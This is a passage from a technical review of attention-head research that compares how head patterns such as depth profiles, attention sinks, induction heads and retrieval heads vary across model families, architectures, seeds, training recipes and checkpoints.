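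The two studies' results differ for the rest of the model. In *SmallKV*, the deeper layers of Qwen2-7B were easier to match, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that deep layers have simpler attention patterns. In *IAM*, the first half of Qwen2-72B was more similar to its smaller relative than the second half was. The studies used different models and measures of similarity, and either could explain the conflicting results.

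Replacing the attention matrices in the second half of Qwen2-72B's layers with their partners from Qwen2-7B raised the logarithm of the model's perplexity from 2.14 to 2.41. Using partners from Qwen2-0.5B raised it to 2.58. The partners were close enough for the model to keep working, but the remaining differences made its predictions worse.

Zhao and colleagues also replaced blocks of eight layers at a time and measured accuracy on MMLU. Replacing either of the first two blocks reduced Qwen2-72B's accuracy to about 0.55, while replacing any later block left it between 0.68 and 0.83. Replacement reduced accuracy least in two regions, layers 16 to 40 and the last 16 layers. Llama-3.1-70B had only one such region, at the end.

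Those two large models have the same layout, with 80 layers, 64 heads and 8 key-value heads per layer, and a width of 8,192. If layer and head counts determined how attention is organised across depth, we would expect the same regions in both. The comparison is imperfect because the replacements for the Llama model came from Llama-3.2-1B, and a different small model might have given a different result. Still, it is the closest either study comes to holding the layout fixed while changing the model family.

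## Comparisons across model families

Qwen2-72B and Llama-3.1-70B are only two models, so a difference between them could be specific to one of them. Some studies cover more models and families, but they measure different properties of heads and reach different conclusions about how much a model's design matters.

### Marginal attention

Maiorca and colleagues made the broadest of these comparisons, with 67 open models of 0.27 to 117 billion parameters. They measure marginal attention, which is the average attention a head pays to a token, multiplied by the size of what the head takes from that token. For head h and token s in a text of n tokens, it is

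$$m_{h,s} = \lVert v_{h,s} W_{O,h} \rVert \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} A_{h,t,s}$$

where A_{h,t,s} is the weight that reading token t gives to token s, v_{h,s} is the value of token s in head h, and W_{O,h} is the head's output matrix.

In the "The cat sat" example, the three columns of the attention matrix average 0.72, 0.25 and 0.03. If "The" is an attention sink with a norm of 0.1 after the output matrix, and the other two tokens have norms of 2, the head's marginal attention is 0.07 for "The", 0.49 for "cat" and 0.06 for "sat".

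Doing this for every head gives a table with one row per head and one column per token. The column sums give the per-token marginal attention, which is how much attention each token receives from the whole model. The row sums give the per-head marginal attention, which is how much each head contributes to the model's total. Maiorca and colleagues rescale both profiles so that each sums to one.

The per-head profile depends heavily on the norms. Without them, every row would add up to 1, because attention weights always do, and every head would have the same share. The profile therefore measures how much each head writes, and is more like output norm than attention entropy. Two models could have the same per-head profile and quite different entropy maps.

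### How much heads write at each depth

For the per-head comparison, Maiorca and colleagues averaged each model's profile over 170 documents of 17 kinds, grouped the heads into ten bins by relative depth, and computed the Spearman correlation between models. They repeated this with the norm of each head's output, which was missing for one model.

| What the two models share | Pairs | Per-head marginal attention | Output norm |
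|---|---|---|---|
| One descends from the other | 17 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Family | 55 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Architecture but not family | 108 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Neither | 2,031 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Any pair, with heads shuffled | 2,211 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The profiles of a model and its descendant correlate at 0.99. A single model's profiles from two halves of the documents also correlate at 0.99, so the model and its descendant are about as similar as this method can detect. Further training seems to leave the distribution over depth almost unchanged.

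These are layer profiles and can't show whether individual heads correspond. The stored data contained only one value norm per layer, so every head in a layer received the layer's average. This has little effect on the comparison between models, because the depth bins average over the heads in a layer. Scores computed from whole layers agree with those in the table to three decimal places.

The third row of the table depends on what counts as one architecture, which the paper doesn't define. The paper's totals of 28 architectures and 108 pairs fit a grouping by model class in Hugging Face's transformers library, the usual software for running open models. A class is the code for one design, and the Llama class, for example, also runs the Yi, SmolLM2, TinyLlama and Falcon3 models. Grouping models by equal numbers of layers and heads doesn't fit, because it would give about 120 pairs from different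 families.

"Architecture" here therefore means a general design whose configuration can vary. The Llama-class models in the study have 22 to 48 layers and 12 to 32 heads per layer, and only some use grouped-query attention. They share rotary embeddings, the placement of their normalisation steps and the type of feed-forward step. If models with such varied configurations still correlate at about 0.82, a similar depth profile doesn't require the same configuration.

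The same-family pairs share a design and much of their training, while the 108 pairs in the third row share only the design. If the training data and recipe strongly affected the depth profile, the same-family pairs should be clearly more similar. But they score 0.04 lower on per-head marginal attention and 0.04 higher on output norm, so the table shows no consistent effect of this kind. The correlation drops from 0.82 to 0.37 when the models don't share a design.

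This is the best evidence so far that design shapes part of the pattern, but the groups of pairs are uneven. About 90 of the 108 pairs are within the Llama class, so the 0.82 mostly reflects that one design. Similarly, 32 of the 55 same-family pairs come from nine Qwen2.5 models. If those models differ more from one another than models in other families do, they would lower the same-family figure. Each model also appears in many pairs, which makes the gap of 0.04 even less certain.

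Some of the 108 pairs also consist of related models. SmolVLM, a model that also takes images as input, was built from one SmolLM2 model, but its pairs with the other SmolLM2 models count as "different family". The same is true of LLaVA and Mistral, and of Qwen2.5-Coder and Qwen2.5. There seem to be 14 such pairs. Even if all 14 correlated perfectly, the other 94 would still have an average correlation of 0.79, so the related pairs don't explain the result.

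The drop to 0.37 is harder to interpret because models of different classes often come from different years. The study includes GPT-J from 2021 and OPT and BLOOM from 2022, but its Llama-class models are from 2023 or later, when developers had also changed their data and training recipes.

The statistic may also exaggerate the effect of design. OLMo-2 normalises the output of each attention layer before adding it to the token's vector. Doubling a layer's output matrix would therefore double that layer's marginal attention without changing the model's predictions, whereas the same change would alter the predictions of a Llama-class model. Norms at different depths are thus not directly comparable across these designs, and the low correlation may partly reflect differences in scale that do not affect predictions.

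### Which tokens receive attention

The per-token profile gives a very different result. Tokenizers split the same text differently, so Maiorca and colleagues assign each token's value to all its characters. They then rank the characters by value, subtract the average rank within each of 50 stretches of the document, and correlate the remainders between models. Without the subtraction, two models could agree simply because early tokens receive more attention.

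Over 850 documents, two models' profiles of the same document have an average correlation of 0.76, compared with 0.01 when the profiles come from different documents. The agreement therefore depends on the text. It doesn't come from punctuation, since deleting punctuation and spaces raises the correlation slightly.

| What the two models share | Pairs | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Base model and its instruct version | 12 | 0.97 |
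| Vision model and the text model behind it | 3 | 0.94 |
| Family and data, but different sizes | 22 | 0.89 |
| Everything except the seed (Pythia) | 225 | 0.82 |
| Architecture, but different developers | 28 | 0.79 |
| None of these | 85 | 0.76 |

The seed row includes very small models, down to 14 million parameters, which agree less, while the ten runs of Pythia-410M have an average correlation of 0.90. Sharing an architecture raises the correlation between different developers' models by only 0.03, much less than the standard deviation among pairs, which is 0.06 in one group and 0.09 in the other. So design seems to matter much less for which tokens receive attention than for how much heads write at each depth.

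The agreement is weaker on text without normal structure, and the correlation between two models falls to 0.41 on computer-generated documents such as random strings of the four DNA letters. To find out what the shared profile reflects, Maiorca and colleagues tried to predict it from properties of the words. Grammatical role predicted it best, followed by surface features such as length and capitalisation. All the properties together gave a correlation of 0.52. A single model's profile correlates with the average of the others at 0.88, so much of the shared pattern remains unexplained.

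One proposed explanation is that models learn to attend to the tokens that matter for predicting the text. A token's influence is defined as how much the model's predictions change when the token's vector moves slightly. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, influence and per-token marginal attention have a correlation of 0.64.

They also prove that models with similar predictions must have similar influences. Suppose two models' scores for the next token differ by at most δ, both before and after a token's vector moves a distance r. The changes in their scores then differ by at most 2δ. Each change equals r times the model's slope in that direction, with an error of at most Mr²/2, where M limits how quickly the slope can change. Allowing for both errors and dividing by r, the two slopes differ by at most

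$$\frac{2\delta}{r} + Mr$$

The bound reaches its minimum of 2√(2Mδ) when r = √(2δ/M). With M = 1, the slopes differ by at most 0.4 when δ = 0.02 and by at most 0.2 when δ = 0.005. The rest of the proof adds up these differences over all tokens. It also assumes that each prediction depends to some degree on the last token read and that influence fades with distance.

The theorem covers influence, and the link from influence to attention is only empirical. In a test on 26 pairs of models with the same tokenizer, the further apart two models' predictions were, the less their influences agreed (correlation -0.88). Agreement in attention also fell as predictions diverged, but only among models that shared a tokenizer.

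Another test used four Mamba models, which have no attention and instead carry information forward in a running memory. The influence of tokens on these models' predictions correlated with the transformers' shared attention profile at 0.42 to 0.47, compared with 0.50 for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a transformer. The tokens that transformers attend to are thus largely the ones that matter for prediction in the Mamba models too.

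If the shared profile comes from learning to predict text, an untrained model shouldn't have it. Maiorca and colleagues measured the profile of Pythia-410M at 28 checkpoints from one training run, using 60 passages of up to 512 tokens, and compared it with the average profile of four trained models from other families. Before training, the model had its complete architecture but random weights, and the correlation was near zero.

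The correlation stayed flat until the model's prediction error fell below 2.51 bits per character, the error of a bigram model, which predicts each token only from the one before. It then rose quickly, with most of the rise complete by training step 8,000 of 143,000, and ended at 0.84.

This was a single run on short passages, so the timing may differ elsewhere. But the near-zero start shows that the architecture does not produce the shared profile without training. Attention is nearly uniform at the start of training, so there is little variation for two models to share once the effect of position is removed.

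### Score distributions in Llama, OLMo-2 and Qwen2.5

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues compare 14 models on 12 scores. For each score, they pool the values from all of a model's heads, regardless of depth, into one distribution, and compute the Wasserstein distance between the models' distributions. Two models are close on a score if similar proportions of their heads have high, middling and low values.

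Models from the same family have similar average first-token weights, and the three families are mostly separate. The models' numbers of layers and heads don't explain this grouping.

| Model | Layers × heads | Total heads |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 × 32 | 1,024 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 × 24 | 672 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32 × 32 | 1,024 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 24 × 14 | 336 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28 × 12 | 336 |
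| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 × 28 | 784 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 × 40 | 1,920 |

Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B have the same layout but fall into different groups. The Qwen2.5 models up to 7B have different layouts but fall into the same group. The two Llama models are related by pruning, so their similarity is weaker evidence.

For this statistic, equal layer and head counts are neither necessary nor sufficient for models to group together. But the three families are also three model classes, as defined in the 67-model comparison. Llama and OLMo-2, for example, differ in where they normalise and in whether heads share keys and values. The grouping could therefore come from the architecture, the training or both, and comparing these 14 models can't show which.

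How the model families group also depends on the score used. First-token weight separates all three families, but when heads are scored by output norm divided by the layer's average, the Llama and OLMo-2 models are closer to each other than either is to Qwen2.5. A researcher who used only the second score would conclude that Qwen2.5 is unusual.

Qwen2.5-14B is the exception to the family pattern. Its first-token weights are distributed more like those of the Llama models than those of the smaller Qwen2.5 models. One likely reason is that its attention sink is in the same position as Llama-3.1-8B's, while Qwen2.5-7B's is in a different position.

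That can't be the whole explanation, because the 14B model also differs from the rest of its family on most other scores, including entropy, which doesn't depend on which token is the sink. It resembles them only in the average norm of its value vectors, whether or not that norm is divided by the layer's average. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues suggest that heads may specialise differently in larger models. All the Qwen2.5 models share their pretraining data, but the Qwen Team hasn't published how many tokens each size was trained on, so the length of training could have contributed. With only one model at this size, we also can't tell whether the difference comes from its size or from something peculiar to its training run.

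Fine-tuning has almost no effect on the distributions. The OLMo-2 developers published the 7B model after each stage of post-training: training on example answers, training on preferred and rejected answers, and reinforcement learning. On all 12 scores, the distances among these versions and the base model were the smallest in the comparison. The instruct versions of Llama and Qwen2.5 were just as close to their base models. These results and the correlation of 0.99 in the study by Maiorca and colleagues make it likely that pretraining sets these patterns and later stages mostly preserve them.

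Models with similar distributions can still differ in how many heads they can do without. The table shows the largest share of heads that Sandoval-Segura and colleagues could switch off in the four OLMo-2 versions while keeping accuracy within about one percentage point. Each figure uses the best score other than first-token weight.

| Version of OLMo-2-7B | MMLU | PIQA | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|
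| Base | 8.3% | 22.7% | 16.1% |
| After example answers | 19.0% | 20.1% | 19.0% |
| After preferred answers | 20.6% | 15.9% | 16.9% |
| After reinforcement learning | 19.5% | 26.8% | 20.9% |

On MMLU, the share more than doubles after the first stage. It doesn't jump like this on the other two datasets, so the cause may be how the fine-tuned models handle exam questions. The figures are rough, because a small change in accuracy can move a model across the one-point limit, but they show that a model's tolerance for losing heads can change while its score distributions stay almost the same.

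### Switching off heads in Pythia and Qwen2.5

Venkatesh tested three sizes each of Pythia and Qwen2.5 to find out how many heads a model needs for a given task. Each task depends on a circuit, which is a set of heads and other parts that together produce one behaviour.

The first task is to complete a sentence with the right name. If Mary and John go to a shop and John then hands something over, the model should name Mary as the recipient. Venkatesh measured how much higher the right name scored than the wrong one. The second task is to continue a random sequence that has appeared before, and the third is to complete a short fact with a single token, such as the capital of France.

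Venkatesh ranked the heads by how much removing each one hurt performance, then removed them in that order until a model had lost 80% of its performance. One set of facts contained those that each model knew, and the other contained those that all three models in its family knew.

| Model | Names | Repeated sequences | Facts the model knew | Facts the family knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | Over 20 | 135 | 135 |
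| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 36 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 4 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

Two of these numbers need careful interpretation. Pythia-160M predicted repeated sequences worse than chance, so it had no such circuit to break. For Qwen2.5-0.5B on facts, the paper's table gives one removal, but the text also gives eight.

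Venkatesh's first argument for grouped-query attention is that a shared set of keys and values can become a bottleneck for several heads at once. This can't happen in Pythia, where every head has its own set. The pattern also held on all three tasks and at every size. Size alone can't explain the gap, because a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters still needed fewer removals on repeated sequences than a Pythia model with 1.4 billion.

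But each removal disables one head in Pythia and several in Qwen2.5, where Venkatesh removed a set of values shared by seven heads in the 0.5B and 7B models and six in the 1.5B model. This affects which heads rank as most important. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the top five for the name task are heads 6 to 10 of the first layer (counting from 0), which all share one set of values.

Counting disabled heads changes the result for names. Breaking the name circuit took six or seven heads in Qwen2.5 but only two to five in Pythia, so Pythia's circuits are more concentrated by this count. For repeated sequences, six removals in Qwen2.5-1.5B could disable up to 36 of 336 heads, compared with 22 of 384 in Pythia-1.4B. The Qwen2.5 number may be lower if several removals hit the same group.

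The gap for facts mostly remains. Six heads were enough in Qwen2.5-1.5B, while Pythia-1.4B needed 36 or 50. But Pythia-6.9B needed only four for the facts it could recall, and 93 for the easier facts that all three Pythia models could recall. Switching off the output of one Qwen2.5 head at a time, without changing the values it shares with other heads, would be a simple way to make the counts comparable.

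It is also unclear whether the removals broke specific circuits. In Qwen2.5-1.5B and 7B, the critical heads for both names and facts are in the first layer, where damage might disrupt all later processing. Venkatesh found that removing a random head from a middle layer did no harm, but that is weak evidence about the first layer. In the 1.5B model, the removal made the wrong name more likely than the right one. This might be a precise effect, or the model might be badly damaged and favor the wrong name because it appears twice in the sentence and the right one only once. Testing an unrelated task after the same removal would help show whether the damage was specific.

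Venkatesh also reports that Qwen2.5 relies on the same heads for both sets of facts, while Pythia's most important heads change. But the two sets overlap much more in Qwen2.5, where the 230 facts that all three models share make up 70% to 86% of the facts each model knows. In Pythia, the 84 shared facts make up only 32% of the facts the 1.4B model knows and 24% of those the 6.9B model knows. For Pythia-160M the share is 92%, and the number of removals didn't change between the sets for that model either. Much of the difference in stability between the families may therefore come from the choice of facts.

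All three Qwen2.5 models use grouped-query attention, but their critical heads are not all in the same layers. In the 0.5B model, these heads are in the last layer for names and the fifth layer for facts. In the 1.5B and 7B models, they are in the first layer for both. The 0.5B and 1.5B models differ even though both have two key-value heads per layer. Grouped-query attention might encourage a bottleneck, but it doesn't determine where the bottleneck is.

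The evidence for grouped-query attention is weak for names and uncertain for repeated sequences because of how removals are counted, even leaving aside the differences in training that Venkatesh acknowledges. It is stronger for facts. *Cognitive Mirrors* found that only a small share of heads specialises in each kind of reasoning in all its Llama, Qwen3 and Yi models, but these all use grouped-query attention, so the finding doesn't help to decide the matter.

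### Why the studies give different answers

The studies appear to conflict, partly because "architecture" means something different in each. In the first, it means a model class, and a shared design seems to matter more than a shared family. In the second, it means layer and head counts, which don't matter, while families do. In the third, it means the sharing of keys and values, and the attention mechanism matters more than size.

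The rest comes from what they measure. Three invented models, each with two layers of two heads, show that a depth profile and a distribution can disagree completely.

| Model | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.9 | 0.1, 0.1 |
| B | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.9 |
| C | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.4, 0.4 |

Models A and B have identical distributions, with a Wasserstein distance of zero, but opposite depth profiles. Models A and C have the same layer ranking, so their depth profiles have a Spearman correlation of 1, but the Wasserstein distance between their distributions is 0.3. Maiorca and colleagues would group A with C, while Sandoval-Segura and colleagues would group A with B.

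The Qwen2.5 family may be a real example. Its 0.5B, 1.5B and 7B models have similar score distributions, yet Venkatesh found that the critical heads in the smallest model are at the opposite end of the network from those in the two larger ones. Both results can be correct, because pooling the heads discards their positions and because a head's score doesn't measure how much a task depends on it.

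Depth profiles of importance can also group models differently from depth profiles of activity. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) measured how important each head is for reproducing memorised text and averaged the results by layer. Pythia models of different sizes had an average similarity of nearly 0.9. Similarity between families was generally lower, especially for StarCoder, which was trained mainly on code. But the first three generations of OLMo were alike, even though their developers changed the placement of normalisation and the attention pattern between generations.

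That result points towards training more than the 67-model comparison does. But the paper attributes the result to each family's recipe, meaning the model, data and training algorithm together, so it doesn't separate architecture from training either.

Even within one model, two stable rankings of attention heads can be almost unrelated. Maiorca and colleagues, who used per-head profiles to decide how much of the key-value cache each head should keep, measured which heads matter while a model reads a document and while it repeats the document. In Qwen3-8B, each ranking barely changes from one document to the next, with correlations of 0.96 for reading and 0.98 for repeating, but the correlation between the two rankings is only 0.13.

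The method of setting the cache budget greatly affected Qwen3-8B's scores. With the cache cut to a quarter of its size, the model scored 94.8 on a set of long-text tasks when the budget was based on it repeating documents, and 61.1 when the budget was based on it reading them.

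## Same architecture, different training

Comparing public model families does not show how much a head map would change if developers trained the same architecture differently. Researchers have studied this by varying the seed, the training recipe, the length of training and the starting weights.

### Repeated runs with different seeds

Bali and colleagues trained 26 kinds of small GPT-style models. Twenty-four of them cover every combination of 2, 4 or 8 layers, 8 or 16 heads per layer, feed-forward steps or none, and the Adam or AdamW optimiser. The other two are GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, with each optimiser. The optimiser is part of training, so these are 13 architectures, although the researchers count 26. They trained each of the 24 smaller kinds 50 times and each kind of GPT-2 small five times, for a total of 1,210 runs. Runs of the same kind differ only in the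 seed.

For each kind, they chose one run as a reference and computed best-match scores between its heads and those in the same layer of every other run, using 100 prompts of about 15 to 80 tokens. In an 8-layer model with 8 heads per layer, the average score was 1.0 in the first layer and about 0.70 in the fifth. Early and late layers generally scored higher than middle ones.

The score of 1.0 may be weak evidence about individual heads, because heads in the early and late layers of a single run also resemble one another more than heads in the middle layers do. In the 573M model that Chen and colleagues trained, for example, every first-layer head spread its attention almost evenly, and any two such heads would have a similarity close to 1.

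The 0.70 score is also hard to judge without a baseline, because the best of eight unrelated heads may score high by chance. The score alone doesn't establish that a middle-layer head has a counterpart in other runs.

When the researchers allowed matches in any layer, most heads' best match was still at or near the same depth, although heads in the middle layers more often matched heads in neighbouring layers. A second analysis placed heads from all the models on a plane according to their outputs, and these also grouped by relative depth. Different training runs therefore seem to produce similar kinds of head at a given depth, but not with the same numbering within the layer.

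Deeper models have a larger gap between their most and least stable layers. In the 8- and 12-layer models, the least stable layer lies between 40% and 80% of the way through the stack. The evidence for an effect of depth comes mainly from the models with 2, 4 and 8 layers, which were all trained on the same 2 billion tokens. The 12-layer model, GPT-2 small, is harder to compare with them because it was trained on 9 billion tokens from a different dataset, with only five runs per optimiser.

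The researchers also cut 20 texts to lengths of 5, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 words, and stability fell sharply as the prompts grew. Unrelated heads look less alike on longer texts too, so part of this fall would happen anyway. Still, some of Chen and colleagues' tasks use documents of several thousand tokens, and agreement between runs on texts that long could be lower than 0.70.

### Weight decay

AdamW applies weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each update, separately from the rest of Adam's calculation. With AdamW, heads were clearly more stable in the 8- and 12-layer models and in all the models without feed-forward steps, but only slightly more stable in the 2- and 4-layer models with feed-forward steps. Prediction error on new text barely changed. A training setting can therefore affect how closely two runs match, even with the same architecture.

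Bali and colleagues suggest that weight decay helps by keeping weights from growing. Layers with larger query weights tended to be less stable, with correlations between -0.03 and -0.96 in models with at least four layers. (In two-layer models, the correlation is always 1 or -1 because there are only two points.) But query weight size and stability both change with depth, so neither need cause the other.

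Weight decay could also raise the best-match score without making runs learn the same heads. It can shrink the queries and keys, which makes the attention scores smaller, and the softmax then spreads attention more evenly across tokens. Suppose the token "sat" in "The cat sat" has scores of 2, 1 and 0 for the three tokens in one head and 0, 1 and 2 in another. The two rows of attention weights have a cosine similarity of 0.35. Halving all the scores raises the similarity to 0.73, although one head still attends most to "The" and the other to "sat". To rule this out, one would need to check whether AdamW also makes heads within a single run more alike.

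### What differs between runs

The less stable heads can be important. Bali and colleagues removed heads one at a time and measured how much the prediction error rose. In later layers, removing the heads that varied most between runs tended to raise the error more, though the correlations were small and noisy.

The token vectors that pass from layer to layer were more similar between runs than the heads were. The researchers compared these vectors using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similarly two models arrange the same set of texts, with 1 meaning the same arrangement. CKA and the best-match score are on different scales, so the size of the gap means little. But the result fits Maiorca and colleagues' finding that largely the same tokens receive attention across ten runs of Pythia-410M. The heads may do much the same work overall in each run, with the work divided differently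 among them.

### Two training recipes for a vision transformer

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats each as a token. Every patch can attend to every other, so the architecture doesn't force heads to attend to nearby patches. *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol* (Santiago Toledo and Martínez, 2026) summarizes earlier work by Raghu and colleagues on how training data affects this. Large vision transformers developed heads that attended to nearby patches in their early layers after training on about 300 million images, but not after training on 1.2 million. A smaller model developed some even with the smaller dataset. The amount of data therefore changed the pattern within one architecture, and the amount needed seemed to depend on the model's size.

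Santiago Toledo and Martínez kept the data the same and changed the training recipe. Their model has 8 layers with 8 heads each, a width of 192 and about 2.4 million parameters. They trained it on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with the same optimiser and learning-rate schedule each time. The basic recipe only cropped and flipped the images at random. The fuller recipe added CutMix, AutoAugment and label smoothing. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another and mixes their labels in proportion to the area. AutoAugment changes colours and shapes, and label smoothing makes the target labels slightly less certain.

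The table shows all eight combinations. Each range spans the lowest to highest values among the 64 heads. Attention distance is the average distance between a patch and the patches it attends to, divided by the diagonal of the 8 × 8 grid.

| Added techniques | Accuracy | Attention distance | Attention entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.5% | 0.316–0.588 | 0.551–0.958 |
| Label smoothing | 49.2% | 0.315–0.463 | 0.635–0.948 |
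| AutoAugment | 55.2% | 0.254–0.436 | 0.763–0.986 |
| AutoAugment and label smoothing | 55.6% | 0.210–0.449 | 0.644–0.967 |
| CutMix | 55.1% | 0.021–0.427 | 0.096–0.941 |
| CutMix and label smoothing | 55.1% | 0.024–0.492 | 0.106–0.953 |
| CutMix and AutoAugment | 60.3% | 0.009–0.481 | 0.054–0.959 |
| All three | 63.4% | 0.008–0.482 | 0.047–0.975 |

Every model trained with CutMix has at least one head with a mean attention distance of 0.024 or less, while no other model has a head below 0.210. Evenly spread attention would give a distance of about 0.42. One head in a CutMix model has a distance of 0.008. Since neighbouring patches are 0.101 apart, that head must keep more than 90% of its attention weight on the query patch itself.

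The pattern across layers also changed. With the basic recipe, neither distance nor entropy followed a clear pattern from layer to layer, but when all three techniques were used, the first layer had the shortest distances and distance generally increased with depth. So in this model, the number of layers didn't determine how distance varied across them.

CutMix alone and AutoAugment alone gave almost the same accuracy, but only CutMix produced very short distances, so better accuracy doesn't explain the difference. Santiago Toledo and Martínez think CutMix has this effect because the model must often recognise an object from part of an image, which makes nearby details more useful.

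All the models were trained with the same seed, so the size of each difference is uncertain. The sharp split is still unlikely to be due to chance, because if CutMix had no effect, the four models trained with it would have the four lowest minimum distances only one time in 70. A bigger concern is that models with other starting weights might respond differently to CutMix. The runs may also have differed in length, since each run stopped when its accuracy on held-out images had not improved for 20 passes through the data.

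The effect was also much smaller on the two other datasets. The lowest distance fell from 0.317 to 0.199 on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and from 0.301 to 0.244 on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200. These experiments show that a recipe can change a head map substantially, but not how much ordinary differences between language-model recipes matter, since nearly all of those recipes share the same objective, next-token prediction.

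### One model at different points in training

Comparing checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, is another way to vary training while the architecture stays fixed. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) follows three models, each with about a billion active parameters, from early training to the end. Pythia 1B has 16 layers with 8 heads each, and OLMo 1B has 16 layers with 16 heads each. OLMoE has the same number of heads as OLMo 1B, but each of its feed-forward steps consists of 64 smaller networks, called experts, and eight of them process each token.

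Xu gave the models sequences of 256 random tokens and measured where the last token attended. Xu counted a head as a sink head if the first token received at least 30 times as much attention as a typical other token and no other pattern Xu tested for was stronger. A head can pass that threshold with only about a tenth of its attention on the first token. The table shows the share of sink heads.

| Tokens of training | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
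|---|---|---|---|
| 6 billion | 11% | – | – |
| 20–23 billion | 30% | 0% | 4% |
| 80–117 billion | 46% | 7% | 42% |
| 264–419 billion | 58% | 70% | 51% |
| 1,350–1,677 billion | – | 81% | 72% |
| End of training | 58% | 81% | 76% |

Pythia's training ended at 300 billion tokens, OLMo's at 3,048 billion and OLMoE's at 5,117 billion.

The OLMo column shows how much training length alone can matter. At 117 billion tokens, the model had 19 sink heads, all in the fourth, fifth and sixth layers. At 264 billion, it had 180, spread over every layer from the third to the last. Someone who didn't know that both checkpoints came from the same model could easily think they had different architectures. Xu calls the change a sharp transition, but the study has no checkpoint between the two, so the change could have been spread over 147 billion tokens, about half as many as Pythia was trained on in total.

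Xu uses the comparison of Pythia with OLMo to test the effect of the training corpus, because both are dense models (without experts) of similar size. Pythia was trained on the Pile, and Xu reports that both OLMo models were trained on DCLM, a newer corpus. But Pythia also has half as many heads per layer and arranges its layers differently, so the difference can't be attributed to the corpus alone.

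OLMo and OLMoE are a closer pair. After a little over 100 billion training tokens, 7% of heads in OLMo and 42% in OLMoE were sink heads, but the final shares differed by only five percentage points. If the two models had the same training data, OLMoE's experts may have affected when sinks formed more than the final number of sinks. But with one run of each model, the difference in timing could also come from the random seed.

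### The first two layers

None of the three models had a sink head in the first two layers at any checkpoint. Xu concludes that this absence is "an architectural property, not a learned outcome", and points out that earlier researchers saw the same thing in a fully trained Llama-2-7B.

At the start of Pythia's training, no layer had any sink heads. The other layers acquired them during training, but the first two did not. This difference could still be a result of learning, if training on text gives every model a use for sinks in later layers and none in the first two. Xu argues that the second layer can't use a sink because its input does not yet combine information from several tokens. But a first layer without sink heads can still move information between tokens, and its output goes straight to the second layer.

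The layers without sink heads may extend deeper in some models. Pythia never developed a sink head in its first four layers, whereas 14 of the 16 heads in OLMo's third layer were sink heads by the end of training. A stronger test of the architectural explanation would be to train one architecture on very different data or with a different objective, and check whether the first two layers still have no sink heads.

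### Heads that change their role

Induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, appeared much earlier than most of the sinks. OLMo had three strong induction heads by 23 billion tokens, but it took 264 billion tokens for half its heads to become sink heads. In OLMoE, the figures were 20 billion and 419 billion.

The number of induction heads then stayed about the same, but which heads they were often changed. Xu compared the first set of strong induction heads in each model with the final set by dividing the number of heads in both sets by the number in at least one. The overlap was 0.33 in Pythia and OLMo and 0.29 in OLMoE. The final sets have only three or four heads, so a single head can change these figures a lot. OLMo only gained heads, while the other two models also lost some. In OLMoE, the two strongest early induction heads had almost no induction pattern left at the end.

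In Pythia, three of the heads that stopped showing the pattern turned into sink heads. Removing them when they first showed the pattern lowered accuracy on repeated sequences by 10.2 percentage points, but removing them at the end of training made no noticeable difference. In OLMoE, one former induction head began attending to earlier copies of the current token. Removing it at the end of training still lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, perhaps because finding the earlier copy is a step in continuing the sequence.

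By contrast, more heads became sinks during training, and none stopped being sinks. A final map therefore shows what the head at each position does at the end of training. A sink head may have had that role for a long time, while an induction head may have taken over late in training from a head that now does something else.

These histories come from three individual runs, and Xu expects other runs to involve other heads. In the companion paper *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), Xu trained a 51-million-parameter model with six seeds, and different heads performed the same task in different runs.

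### Retrieval heads in related and unrelated models

If random seeds and early training determine what each head does, the same heads should do the same jobs in models that share starting weights, but not in models trained separately. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested this for retrieval heads, which copy information from a long text into the answer.

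Researchers hid a sentence in texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and asked each model about it. A head counts as copying a token if its largest attention weight falls on that token in the hidden sentence when the model writes the same token. The retrieval score is the share of the hidden sentence's tokens that the head copies, averaged over about 600 tests. In every model, about 3% to 6% of heads scored above 0.1, and 45% to 73% scored zero.

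The retrieval scores of each base model's heads correlated above 0.8 with those of the same heads in its derivatives. The derivatives included a version of Llama-2-7B trained further on long texts, a chat version of Qwen1.5-14B, and Mixtral-8x7B. Mistral probably built Mixtral from Mistral-7B by replacing each feed-forward step with several experts, so even this architectural change left the retrieval heads largely in place.

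The correlations between families were below 0.1. Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Yi-6B all have 32 layers of 32 heads, according to their published configurations, yet their retrieval heads are in different positions. Wu and colleagues attribute the low correlations to "distinct pretraining recipes", but a second run of the same recipe could give equally low correlations, because a new seed is enough to change the order of heads within a layer.

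The low correlations don't rule out a similar layer profile either. Suppose 5% of the heads in each of two models are retrieval heads, and they all lie at random positions within the same half of the layers in both models. If every retrieval head scores 1 and every other head 0, the expected correlation over the grid is only 0.05, because retrieval heads are so rare that a shared layer profile hardly affects it. To detect a similar profile, one would have to compare the two models' average scores in each layer.

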